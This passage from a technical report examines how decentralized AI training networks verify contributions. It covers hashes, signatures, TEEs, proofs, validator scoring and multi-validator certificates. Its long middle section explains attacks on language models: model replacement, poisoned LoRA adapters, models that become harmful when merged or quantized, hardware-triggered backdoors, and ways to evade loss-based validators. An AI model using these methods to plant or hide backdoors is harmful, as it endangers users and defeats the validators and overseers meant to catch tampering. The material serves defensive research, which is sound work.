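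The checker still has to trust the chip maker, its certificates and firmware, and the secrecy of every attestation key. Srivastava and colleagues point out that one extracted key removes all the guarantees, and miners have the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail require. The checker also has to read the training program, because the TEE will run a program even if it contains a backdoor.

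Many miners own GPUs without this feature. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way to use them. A TEE on the processor holds the official copy of the model, while the untrusted GPU does most of the computation. The TEE recomputes randomly chosen steps and stops the training if the GPU's results differ by more than a set tolerance. If every check passes, the TEE releases the model with a certificate. The design is meant to catch repeated cheating and can miss a trainer who cheats only once or twice.

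### What live networks use

IOTA comes closest to checking the training itself because its validators rerun part of each miner's work. The validators for Covenant-72B and Teutonic mainly scored the results.

Gensyn has applied its reproducible arithmetic to running models rather than training them. Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe a product built on RepOps that gives each answer a receipt so that others can reproduce it, and Gensyn's documentation also presents the product as a tool for running models. According to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*, the company's main network opened on 22 April 2026, and work on "auditable training" was planned to start in the third quarter.

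Zero-knowledge proofs and TEE statements of training are further from everyday use on open networks. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, judged on 1 December that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. His overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, was written for people interested in international AI agreements.

| Method | What the trainer publishes | What the checker recomputes | Cost | How to cheat |
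|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, order of examples and settings | The largest changes in each epoch | Many full checkpoints, plus the reruns | Forge checkpoints within the tolerance |
| Random audits (OVIG) | Digests of checkpoints, and the files on request | Random intervals | 14.3 percent more computation for a 5 percent audit | Cheat in an interval that the audit misses |
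| Dispute protocols | Digests of checkpoints, sometimes with rounding logs | The auditor repeats the run; the referee repeats one step or operation | At least twice the computation | Control every auditor |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A commitment to the weights, and a proof | Nothing | About 250 seconds for one adapter step at 13 billion parameters | Declare harmful inputs and prove the training honestly |
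| TEEs | A statement signed by the hardware | Nothing | Somewhat slower training | Extract an attestation key |

None of these methods detects poison in the declared data. If the poison plants a backdoor, an honest rerun reproduces it, and a zero-knowledge proof or TEE statement is still valid. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that when a program fetches data from the web, a trusted computer can show which site the data came from, but not that the data is correct. The network can limit the trainer's choices by prescribing the data, though somebody still has to check that data for poison. It can also draw the seed itself, so that the trainer can't try many seeds and submit whichever result suits them.

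## Harmful contributions with valid hashes and signatures, and how networks screen them

A network could adopt every tool described so far and still end up with a backdoored model. The argument is short:

1. A digest depends only on a file's bytes, and a file with a backdoor has a digest like any other.
2. The validity of a signature depends only on the signed bytes and the key. The signing software never runs the model.
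3. An attacker who trains a poisoned model and signs it with their own key therefore has a contribution that passes both checks.

The attacker hasn't forged anything, so a stronger hash function or signature scheme wouldn't help. To reject the contribution, validators have to examine the model's behavior or its weights.

### Do signatures deter attackers?

Defenders of signing can reply that a signed contribution is lasting evidence against whoever made it. If somebody later finds a backdoor, the network can stop paying the key that signed it and re-examine everything else that key submitted. A company such as NVIDIA would lose customers. An anonymous miner loses only what the key is worth, so signing deters an attack only if

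p × (deposit + value of the key's record) > gain from the attack

Here p is the chance that someone discovers the attack and traces it to the key while the network still holds the deposit. Suppose the deposit is $500, the record is worth $1,500 and p is 10 percent. The attacker expects to lose $200, which won't deter someone who stands to gain $10,000.

On an open network, both parts of the left side tend to be small. New keys are easy to create, so a record is worth only the fee and time needed to build another. A backdoor may have no visible effect until somebody uses the trigger, perhaps months after the attacker has collected the rewards and withdrawn the deposit. The network could hold deposits for longer, but honest miners would then have to lock up their money for longer too.

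Signatures are more useful for tracing, but if an attacker signs each update with a new key, the signatures won't show that the updates came from the same source. Finding a bad update also doesn't remove its effect from the combined model.

### Replacing the model in one round

When a network averages contributions, an attacker might expect the honest majority to drown out a bad one. Without a limit on size, it doesn't. Suppose 100 contributors have equal weight and the current model has weights θ. Each of the 99 honest contributors submits θ plus a small change u. The attacker wants to add a change c, and submits θ + 100c. The average is

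(1/100) × [(θ + u₁) + … + (θ + u₉₉) + (θ + 100c)] = θ + (u₁ + … + u₉₉)/100 + c

The division by 100 cancels the attacker's multiplication by 100, so the model receives all of c in one round. The honest changes are still included, so the model keeps improving at its normal task. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) described this attack in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* and called it model replacement. Federated learning is training in which many devices send updates to a central server.

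Covenant-72B's software scales updates relative to their median size. The size, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose that c and each honest update have size s. The attacker's update, 100c, then has size 100s, but the median is still s, so the software shrinks the attacker's update to c before averaging, and the average adds c/100 to the model.

If the attacker holds 20 of the 100 places and submits the same change from each, 20 copies of c remain after scaling, and the model changes by 20c/100, or a fifth of c.

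| Defence and number of attacking identities | Part of c added in one round | Rounds to add all of c |
|---|---|---|
| No size limit, 1 of 100 | All | 1 |
| Scaling to the median size, 1 of 100 | 1/100 | 100 |
| Scaling to the median size, 20 of 100 | 1/5 | 5 |

The last column assumes that honest training doesn't undo the change between rounds. At Covenant-72B's pace of about 21 minutes a round, 100 rounds would take about 35 hours, and five would take less than two hours.

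The 20 identities may have more influence than their number suggests. Honest contributors train on different text, so parts of their changes cancel out, while the attacker's identical changes add up. If the 80 honest changes pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would have size √80 × s, and they would move the model by only 0.09s, compared with the attacker's 0.2s. This is an extreme case, because real honest changes have a good deal in common. If an attacker holds 51 of the 100 places, the median size is the attacker's own, so the limit no longer restricts the attacker's changes.

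### Poisoned adapters

Some networks merge adapters that participants have trained separately. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how little poisoned data it takes to backdoor such an adapter. The adapters worked with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and classified prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to insert unwanted instructions into an AI system. Lelle added 25 injections, each containing a trigger phrase and labeled "harmless", to a clean training set of 546 examples.

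The resulting adapter let through every injection in the test set when the trigger came first. It was right on 95.7 percent of ordinary prompts, the same as an adapter trained without poison. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect. Fifteen were enough for a larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

One of the two kinds of detector Lelle also tested runs the adapter on a set of probe phrases and looks for suspicious changes in its answers. It separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly when some probes resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83 to 87 percent of the poisoned adapters without a false alarm. But the defender has to guess what the trigger might resemble. The trigger cited a particular internet standard, and the adapter also reacted to citations of other standards in the same series 96 percent of the time, but to similar citations from other bodies only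 17 percent of the time. A Llama model trained on the same trigger reacted instead to the common word "per" at the start of the trigger.

The second detector examines the weights, so it needs no probes. It scored a perfect 1.0 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter one (a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing). Validators would have to recalibrate it for each base model and adapter size, using adapters they know are clean.

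Merging doesn't reliably dilute these backdoors. *LoRATK* describes a backdoored adapter that an attacker trains once and merges into many useful adapters without further training. In a re-test, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that merging changed accuracy on the useful task by about one percentage point or less. The backdoor was in the feed-forward layers and the useful adapter changed only the attention layers, so the two barely interfered. For image generators, *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) reports a backdoor that worked 99.8 percent of the time alone and 91.6 percent with four adapters combined. The success rate of a second backdoor, which changed the image's style, fell from 81.4 to 65.5 percent.

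### Models that become harmful when merged

An attacker with two identities can also split a harmful change between two models. Suppose that subtracting a change H from a model's weights would remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The attacker subtracts A from one model and B from the other, choosing them so that A + B = 2H. When somebody averages the models, the result is

½ × [(W₁ − A) + (W₂ − B)] = ½ × (W₁ + W₂) − H

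The merged model contains the full harmful change, though neither source model does. The attacker can then look for a split that leaves each source model behaving normally by itself.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this attack, which it calls TrojanMerge, on pairs of models from three families. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model answered harmfully.

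| Family | Original models | Tampered models, alone | Originals merged | Tampered models merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 and 8.1 | 26.3 and 29.0 | 1.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 and 1.9 | 23.3 and 3.1 | 3.1 | 81.0 |
| Mistral | 25.0 and 21.9 | 23.1 and 26.2 | 24.0 | 85.4 |

Three of the six tampered models were clearly less safe than the originals, and all six lost between 5 and 16 points on MMLU, the knowledge test, so Li and colleagues' description of them as individually benign is only partly true. A validator comparing them with the originals would have noticed. On an open network, though, a miner can present a tampered model as new work, and the validator may have no original to compare it with.

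The attack worked with all four merging methods tested, including one that discards small changes before merging. It was weaker when the merge heavily favoured one model. With a 90 to 10 split, the harmful share for Mistral fell to 46.9 percent. Where the merge settings could be adjusted, the testers searched for the ones that gave the most harmful result, so someone merging carelessly would not always get a result as bad. They merged only two models at a time. A network that averages 20 contributions would dilute two tampered ones unless the attacker enlarged the changes or supplied more of the contributions.

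A validator can catch this attack by testing the merged model before anyone uses it. A jump from 3 to 81 percent is easy to notice, and testing only the combination the network plans to adopt takes far less work than testing every pair, since 20 contributions form 190 pairs.

### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Quantization can trigger harmful behavior because it turns many different weights into the same code. With a scale of 0.02, every weight between 0.11 and 0.13 becomes the code 6. An attacker can adjust the weights within such ranges so the full-precision model behaves well while the quantized model stays as harmful as before.

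Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, did this with models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. The models never swapped friendly and hostile forces in the tests at full precision, but did so in up to 85.02 percent of cases after quantization. The messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn than with real ones.

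GGUF's k-quant formats are harder to attack because the program searches for each scale, so the attacker can't calculate the exact ranges. *Mind the Gap* showed that estimated ranges are enough for an attack. Across three models, the quantized versions produced insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision ones, inserted the attacker's content up to 85.0 points more often, and refused harmless requests up to 30.1 points more often. An attacker can prepare one model for all nine formats tested.

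In these attacks, the attacker supplies the whole model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only an adapter. The base model is genuine and quantized without tampering, and the adapter stays at full precision. The attacker trains the adapter to react to the small errors that quantization introduces into the base model. The table shows the percentage of targeted inputs for which the adapter produced the attacker's chosen decision.

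| Task | Full precision | Five quantization methods used in training | Worst result with new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 7.33 | 47.67 to 94.00 | 24.67 |
| Financial sentiment | 1.33 | 94.33 to 100 | 39.00 |
| Choosing a software function | 0 | 88.00 to 97.60 | 32.80 |

The 7.33 percent is no higher than the rate for the benign adapter the attacker started from, so a full-precision test would not have detected the attack. The attack also worked with quantization software that was not used in training, including GGUF's 4-bit format, where it succeeded 44 and 55 percent of the time on the two tasks tested. With 8-bit quantization, it succeeded only 12 to 16 percent of the time.

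Li and colleagues propose running the same labelled test inputs on the full-precision and quantized versions. For each group of inputs, the tester computes

H = (inputs answered correctly before quantization but wrongly after) / (all inputs in the group)

and rejects the adapter if H exceeds a set limit for any group. Grouping matters because a high overall score can hide a failure on one kind of input. The moderation attack affects a whole class of requests, so an ordinary test set with enough of them would reveal it. An attack that also needed a secret trigger phrase could still pass. The owner has to repeat the test for each quantization setting they use, and an open network doesn't know which settings its users will choose.

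The choice of chip can also be a trigger. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, demonstrates a model that stayed dormant on an NVIDIA A100 but ran a command when the same weights were loaded on an Apple chip. The attack exploits small rounding differences between processors. The digest was the same on both machines, so a validator who tests the exact registered file learns only how it behaves on the validator's own hardware.

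### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

The detectors described above look for particular signs of tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can find every backdoor. The paper gives two main constructions, which rest on different assumptions and hide the backdoor from different kinds of inspection.

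The first works for any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a hidden signature check to the model. If an input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's private key, encoded in tiny changes to the input's values, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves as before. Someone who can only query the clean and backdoored versions can't feasibly find an input on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature. Even someone who has seen some triggered inputs can't make new ones.

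A person who can read the weights might notice the extra machinery. The second construction therefore hides the backdoor from full inspection, but only for a narrower kind of model. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes data through a layer of random weights and trains only what comes after. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly and cheats only in drawing the random weights. For every efficient test T,

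|Pr[T flags a backdoored model] − Pr[T flags a clean model]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the security setting n grows. This holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. It depends on the hardness of a problem known as continuous learning with errors, which is related to lattice problems.

The first result is more worrying for validators. A validator who measures a model's error on test data is only sending it inputs, so this testing cannot guarantee that a submitted model is clean, even with better test data or the clean original for comparison.

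The theorem doesn't imply that all backdoors are undetectable, and Lelle's detectors caught many. The full-inspection result doesn't cover normally trained transformers, the design behind current language models. Both constructions also assume that the attacker controls all of a model's training. A miner on an averaging network submits one compressed change among many, and it is far from clear that a delicate signature check would still work after averaging. A network that picks a single winner gives an attacker more of the control that the theorem assumes.

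The theorem also doesn't rule out prevention. The second construction fails if the attacker can't choose the random numbers, so a network could block it by drawing the seed itself and checking that the miner used it, though such checks take a lot of computation for large models.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

The main test in Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, measures the model's loss, its prediction error on a piece of text, before and after applying an update. Following the Gauntlet paper by Lidin and colleagues,

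score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ stands for the current weights, Δ for the update, D for a small random sample of the training text and L for the loss. The factor β makes the step smaller than in real training, because one contributor's update is noisier than the average of many. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. A harmful or broken update usually raises the loss and gets a negative score.

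#### Assigned and unassigned text

Each miner has to train on text that the network assigns to it. The validator therefore computes the score twice, once on some of the miner's assigned text and once on other text. An update should help more with the text it came from. The validator keeps a running average of the results:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

The last number is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less, and γ sets how slowly the average changes. For a miner who ignores the assigned text, +1 and −1 occur about equally often, so μ stays near zero. μ also stays near zero for a miner who copies another miner's update, because the copied update fits the other miner's text.

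This makes it unprofitable to run Sybil identities that skip the work, but an attacker can still train honestly on the text assigned to each identity, then add the same small harmful change to every update. Each update would still fit its assigned text.

#### Ratings that last

Scores fluctuate from round to round, and the validator has time to test only some of the miners in each round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the miners it tests and uses the rankings to update each miner's lasting rating, much as chess ratings change after each game. It multiplies this rating by μ to get the miner's overall score.

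Faster checks, which cover many more miners, confirm that an update arrived on time and has the right format. In the earlier, 1.2-billion-parameter run, each miner also sent two values from every tensor of its model so the validator could see whether the miner had fallen more than about three steps behind. Each failed check cut μ by a quarter, so five failures in a row would have reduced it to less than a quarter of its starting value.

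In that run, validators could fully test five miners per round, and the model took in updates from 15. An accepted miner therefore faced the full test in at most about one round in three, on average. An attacker could earn a good rating with honest work and then send a harmful update in a round when nobody tests it. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one bad submission can get in before the miner's score drops, and that some malicious behaviour may never affect the score.

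Scaling the updates limits the damage from one such submission. The earlier run scaled every update to the same size and then kept only the direction, up or down, of the combined change to each weight. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates using the median size instead. The network also had slightly more active miners than places, so it could quickly replace a miner whose score fell.

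### A backdoor that leaves the average loss alone

In two published simulations, Gauntlet did well at rating miners higher when they trained on more data and lower when they fell behind. Neither simulation included a backdoor, and the way the main score is calculated suggests that a carefully designed one would get through.

Suppose a fraction f of the validator's texts contain the trigger and the backdoor raises the loss on those texts by 5, which is a very large rise. The average loss then rises by 5f. For a sense of scale, the current contest on Subnet 3 ignores differences in loss below 0.0015. The backdoor would have to affect more than 3 texts in 10,000 to cross that line:

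5f > 0.0015, so f > 0.0003

An attacker can choose a phrase that never appears in ordinary text, so that f is zero. The update can then score well because of the honest training it also contains. Compression doesn't prevent this either, because the miner's own software chooses which values to send.

Average loss is therefore a good test of whether a miner did useful work, but it doesn't reliably show whether the work is safe. Validators can add tests for specific harms. Measuring how often the combined model answers dangerous requests would expose TrojanMerge, and repeating the tests on common quantized versions would expose many of the quantization attacks. These tests add fairly little computation because validators can run them at major checkpoints instead of every round. A backdoor with a secret trigger would still pass unless someone guessed something close to the trigger.

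### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

A network can also combine updates using a rule that limits the effect of a few extreme ones. Suppose five contributors propose these changes to one weight: 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1,000. The mean is about 201, while the median, or middle value, is 1.1. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest, is also 1.1. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both rules, which software applies to each weight separately. "Byzantine" is the usual term for participants who may behave in any way.

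Krum, from *Machine Learning with Adversaries* by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), treats each update as a whole. With n updates, of which at most f come from attackers, it computes for each update i

score(i) = sum of the squared distances from i to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

and adopts the update with the lowest score. An update far from all the others gets a high score and loses. The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2.

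| Rule | Most attackers tolerated among 20 | Among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, removing 20 percent at each end | 4 | 20 |
| Median | 9 | 49 |
| Krum | 8 | 48 |

These limits count identities, so an attacker who can register enough keys can exceed any of them.

Even below the limit, attackers keep some influence. Suppose 20 of 100 contributors submit a value for one weight just above everyone else's. The median of all 100 now falls at about the 62nd percentile of the 80 honest values instead of the 50th. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the weight shifts by about a third of their standard deviation. The attackers can do this to every weight, in either direction and in every round. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) used small coordinated changes of this kind to defeat both the trimmed mean and Krum. With a fifth of the participants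 malicious, the attack put backdoors into small image models without reducing accuracy.

The rules also fit badly with the way Covenant-72B's miners compressed their updates. Each miner sent about 1.6 percent of the values, and the rest counted as zero. With 17 accepted updates, the median change to a weight would be zero unless at least nine miners had sent a value for that weight and agreed on its direction. Most of the model would stop learning. Krum avoids this by adopting one miner's complete update, but it discards the other miners' work in that round. The Multi-Krum variant discards less because it averages several of the best-scoring updates.

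Robust rules work best when honest updates resemble one another, because they treat unusual updates as suspect. A miner with rare but valuable text, such as text in a small language, may therefore look like an attacker. Lidin and colleagues rejected the more sophisticated rules for Gauntlet because many of them add a lot of overhead or slow training down, and chose to equalise the sizes of the updates instead.

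### Dishonest validators

All of this screening assumes that validators report their results honestly. A group of validators could give high scores to a partner's poisoned updates, or low scores to rivals so that the partner gets more places. *PoGO* (2025) notes that in Bittensor's original design, where participants rated one another, a dishonest group could inflate its members' scores. A later version compares each validator's scores with the others' and gives more weight to validators with more stake.

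That version, known as Yuma consensus, lowers any score that exceeds the level supported by validators with at least half of the stake. Dishonest validators therefore need a majority of the stake, but very few validators may hold that much. If the largest two hold 30 and 25 percent, they can get any score they agree on accepted. Sybil identities don't help here because splitting a stake among many keys gives no advantage, but a single rich owner can have a majority without colluding with anyone.

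In the earlier Gauntlet run, only the validator with the largest stake chose which updates entered the model. This was the most important decision, and an attacker wouldn't have needed a majority to control it. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could spread this task among several validators.

A validator can also cheat by helping a miner pass. If it picks its own test text, it could tell the miner which text to train on, or mine under a second key and train on that text itself. Using a block hash to select the text, as Teutonic does, largely prevents this.

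Hashes and signatures let others check a validator's score. If each validator signs a record containing the digests of the update and the starting model, the seed that selected the test text, and the score, anyone who has the files can repeat the test. A result far from the signed score is evidence that the validator lied or used faulty software, and the network can take some of the validator's stake. The comparison must allow for rounding differences, and a dishonest validator could use that tolerance to favour a partner slightly in every round.

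Someone still has to do the checking, and the files must remain available for it. Scoring one update to a 72-billion-parameter model takes hardware that can run the whole model, which few people outside the group of miners and validators own.

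## Linking the combined model to the contributions inside it

If five miners each sign an update and a network averages them, the digest of the resulting weights won't match that of any signed update. Someone who downloads the model can check all five signatures and still not know whether it contains all five updates, only four of them, or an unregistered sixth as well.

Spoczynski and Melara describe this as a gap in current tools. A single signature doesn't capture the work of several parties, and existing attestation systems can't cover a combination of models while keeping each part easy to check. They call for compound signatures but did not build them. They also worry that checking the signers one after another takes too long, but this matters little here because an ordinary processor checks an elliptic-curve signature in well under a millisecond. At that speed, checking Covenant-72B's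 roughly 90,000 accepted updates would take less than two minutes.

Tying those signatures to the combined model is harder, but re-deriving the model can do it. Averaging takes very little computation compared with training, and anyone who has the starting model and the accepted updates can repeat it without repeating any miner's training, then compare digests. This works only if everyone uses exactly the same inputs and arithmetic.

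### One round, step by step

Take a network with seven validators that requires five of them to agree. A round could run like this:

1. Submissions close at a fixed block on the ledger. By then, each miner has registered the digest of an update.
2. Each validator downloads the updates, checks their digests and publishes a signed list of the ones it holds. An update stays in the round only if at least five validators list it, and those validators have to supply copies to anyone who asks.
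3. A fixed rule picks the accepted set from the validators' scores. The validators write a manifest with the digest of the starting model, the digests of the accepted updates in sorted order, the averaging rule and the digest of the averaging program. They register the manifest's digest on the ledger before anyone computes the average.
4. Every validator computes the new model separately.
5. Each validator signs a statement that contains the round number, the manifest's digest and the new model's digest.
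6. When five signatures name the same model, they form a certificate for it. Miners start the next round only from a model with a certificate.

Now suppose the five miners are Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan and Eve. One weight starts at 5.0, and their updates for it are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. The network subtracts the average. Eve registers her digest and opens her storage bucket, but closes it again after only some participants have downloaded her file. Without the protocol, honest participants could end up with three different models:

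| What the participant does | Calculation | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads Eve's update in time | 5.0 − 2.0/5 | 4.60 |
| Misses it and averages the other four | 5.0 − 1.0/4 | 4.75 |
| Misses it and counts it as zero | 5.0 − 1.0/5 | 4.80 |

In the next round, these participants would train from different weights, so their updates would no longer be changes to the same model.

Under the protocol, the outcome depends on how many validators got the file. If only three did, Eve's update drops out before the manifest exists, and everyone gets 4.75. If five did, it stays in and she can't withdraw it, because the other two validators can fetch it from those five. Everyone then gets 4.60. This also stops Eve from reading the other updates before deciding whether hers should count.

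If a file still disappears after step 3, for example because validators lied about holding it, the validators should sign a replacement manifest with a higher version number. No participant should privately substitute a zero for the missing file.

The certificate can consist of five ordinary signatures, which take up 320 bytes with elliptic curves. Alternatively, the seven validators can each hold a share of one private key, so that any five can jointly produce a single short signature. However, that signature usually hides which five took part, and the network has to issue new shares whenever the group changes. Separate signatures are better for a network that penalises validators who sign a false result.

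A lazy validator could skip the calculation and sign the digest the others published. To prevent this, validators can commit to their digests with salted hashes before anyone reveals a digest.

### Getting the same bits

Computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different sums, so the manifest has to fix the order, along with some less obvious details. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that Gensyn trained on six machines with eight H100 chips each. Anyone can repeat a single training step on one ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. OPEN-1B adds the averaging across machines that Arun and colleagues left to future work in 2025.

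OPEN-1B's software adds the machines' results in pairs, then adds the pairs, always with the lower-numbered machine first. To average five updates, a CPU does an exact division of their sum by five and rounds the answer, while Nvidia's software multiplies the sum by a rounded value of one fifth. The two answers can differ in the last digit unless the divisor is a power of two, so in OPEN-1B every machine multiplies by the same precomputed number. Apple's graphics chips also replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the software makes all the other processors do the same.

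A network like Covenant-72B's would need one more rule, to fix the order of addition when computing an update's size. Its software scales the updates relative to their median size, and computing the size of one update means adding about a billion squares. Adding them in a different order can change the scaling.

Fixing the order slowed communication down, especially with six machines:

| Machines | Standard averaging | Fixed order | Ratio |
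|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.77 seconds | 1.22 seconds | 1.59 |
| 6 | 0.80 seconds | 2.82 seconds | 3.54 |

The jump at six comes from the pairing scheme, which suits powers of two. Overall, OPEN-1B trained about five times more slowly than a version using optimised standard software, mainly because every operation in training had to be reproducible. A network that attests only the averaging can leave the miners' training unchanged and avoid most of that slowdown. In Lidin and colleagues' Covenant-72B run, each miner already downloaded all the accepted updates and averaged them itself, so averaging in a fixed order would have needed no extra communication.

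Another option is to convert each update to whole-number multiples of a tiny fixed unit. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in memory, so only the conversion and the final rounding would need rules.

OPEN-1B shows that the arithmetic can match, but because one operator controlled all the machines, it doesn't show that strangers can agree on which contributions to add.

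Some designs never have one combined model to sign. In Lui and colleagues' general scheme, each miner averages its weights with those of its network neighbours. The miners' models converge under certain conditions, but until then they differ. Validators record agreed parameters on the chain at checkpoints, so such a network could issue certificates only at those checkpoints.

### Splitting the average among miners

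IOTA has two miners compute each slice of the average. Quinque and colleagues cut a layer's weights into one slice for every possible pair of miners, so fifty miners need 1,225 slices. In a test with fifty miners, ten of them deceptive, disagreements between paired miners' results exposed all ten.

The pairing also helps when miners fail. If k of N miners drop out, the network loses a slice only when both of its miners are among them, so the share of slices lost is

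k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The paper's formula gives the share lost, although the paper labels it the share that survives. With five failures among fifty miners, the loss is 0.8 percent.

The same formula gives the share of slices that a Sybil attacker controls. Someone who owns ten of the fifty identities holds both places in 45 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 3.7 percent of the slices, and can submit matching false averages for them. The attacker can find these slices by comparing the ten identities' lists, although Quinque and colleagues argue that miners can't collude because each knows only its own slices. Assigning more miners to each slice would shrink the attacker's share but require more downloading.

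### Two lists for the same round

Covenant-72B's miners relied on a validator to announce which updates to use. A dishonest validator could list five updates for some miners and four for others, and the two groups would end up with different models even though both followed their instructions correctly.

The validator could also sabotage chosen miners by sending them a false list. In the earlier run that Lidin and colleagues describe, such a miner's model would no longer have matched the validator's, so the validator would eventually have cut that miner's score.

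If the validator has to sign its lists, two different signed lists for the same round are proof of misconduct, but someone has to see both to detect it. Registering the manifest's digest on the ledger is safer because everyone then reads the same 32 bytes.

The signing threshold gives some protection even if the ledger is slow or a miner can't reach it. An honest validator signs only one result per round, while a dishonest one may sign two. With n validators and a threshold of k, any two groups large enough to issue a certificate have at least

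2k − n

members in common. With seven validators and a threshold of five, that is three. If only two validators are dishonest, at least one of the three is honest and won't sign twice, so a round can't have two certificates. Three dishonest validators could manage it by showing different lists to the four honest ones. If two honest validators sign each version and the three dishonest ones sign both, each version has five signatures.

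### Who chooses the accepted set

A certificate shows that the validators averaged the listed updates correctly, but not that the list was fair. Covenant-72B had about 24 submissions a round and accepted about 17, and there are 346,104 ways to choose 17 items from 24. A validator free to choose the set could leave out a rival every round, or try many sets and keep the one that changes the model the way the validator wants.

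The rule for selecting updates from their recorded scores must therefore leave no room for discretion, even when scores tie. The record should also list the rejected updates with their scores, because otherwise nobody could notice that one miner's updates are repeatedly rejected despite good results.

In IOTA, any miner who has processed a minimum number of batches qualifies for the merge. The central orchestrator starts the merge once enough miners have reached that minimum, but whoever runs the orchestrator could start the merge early to exclude slower miners.

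In *FLoW3* (Kurada and Baruah, 2023), validators vote instead. Each validator averages the updates from its own group of participants, and the validators then vote on one another's averages using a protocol called Snowball. Each one repeatedly polls a small random sample of the others and accepts an answer once several polls in a row return the same majority.

In the paper's worked example, five validators propose five sets of weights, and all five approve two of them. The example's setting requires five approved sets, so the system falls back on a weighted average. It gives each approved set a share of 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.6 among all five validators. Weights that failed the vote can therefore still enter the model. The fallback also uses trust scores. A validator's score rises when it votes with the final outcome and falls when it doesn't, so a dishonest majority would gain trust.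 A single node still computes the final model.

### When the updates are secret

Some systems hide individual updates because an update can reveal details of the private data used to compute it. In secure aggregation, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If Ana's value is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.4, and they agree on 7, they send 7.2 and −6.6. The total is still 0.6, but neither number is informative alone.

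Hiding updates this way conflicts with most of the protocol above. Validators can't score an update they can't read, and a digest of the disguised version does little to help identify who contributed a backdoor later. If Eve drops out, the random numbers she shared with the others no longer cancel, so the others need a way to reconstruct them. Cryptographic proofs can show that a hidden update is below a size limit, but a small update can still be harmful.

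As a compromise, a trusted execution environment could decrypt the updates, test and average them internally, and sign the digests of the inputs and the result. Users would then have to trust the hardware. Networks such as Covenant-72B's can avoid the problem because they train on public text and publish their updates.

The parts of the protocol are at very different stages:

| Element | Status |
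|---|---|
| One validator announces the accepted set | Deployed in Covenant-72B |
| Every participant computes the average | Deployed in Covenant-72B, without a certificate |
| Two miners compute each slice | Demonstrated for IOTA |
| Validators vote on what to accept | Demonstrated in FLoW3 |
| Averaging that matches bit for bit on different hardware | Demonstrated in OPEN-1B, under one operator |
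| Validators confirm that they hold each update before the set is final | Proposed |
| A threshold of validators signs the result | Common for blockchain payments, only proposed for combined models |

### A family tree with 90,000 parents

Each round's record should include the digest of the previous one. The last record then commits the network to the whole history, since changing any earlier entry would change every digest after it.

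Covenant-72B's training ran for about 5,500 rounds. A record of one round, with the digests of 17 accepted updates, the miners' signatures, five validators' signatures and a few other digests, would be about 2 kilobytes, so the full history would be about 12 megabytes. The accepted updates would fill about 180 terabytes. If the network deletes the updates, the records still identify what went into the model, but nobody can recompute the averages, and users have to trust the validators who signed.

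To prove that one update went into the final model, a miner could present all the records from the update's round onward. A Merkle tree over the rounds makes the proof much shorter. It needs at most 5 digests to place the update among the 17 in its round and 13 to place the round among 5,500, which together take up at most 576 bytes.

Existing formats differ in how well they can describe a model with many parents. An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, such as its datasets, software and base models. It can name any number of components, but it does not prove that the list is accurate. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, notes that CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for such lists, document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Signing the list would identify who vouched for it, but would not let anyone confirm that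 the combined model is the average of the listed contributions.

Sharif's own proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. It links signed statements about the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment and each answer. Each statement contains the digest of the one before it. This suits a company that trains one model from one dataset, but the format has no field for a model with 17 parents. A network could put the parents' digests in a Merkle tree and cite its root, but other people's software couldn't interpret it. The draft was an individual submission, set to expire on 2 October 2026.

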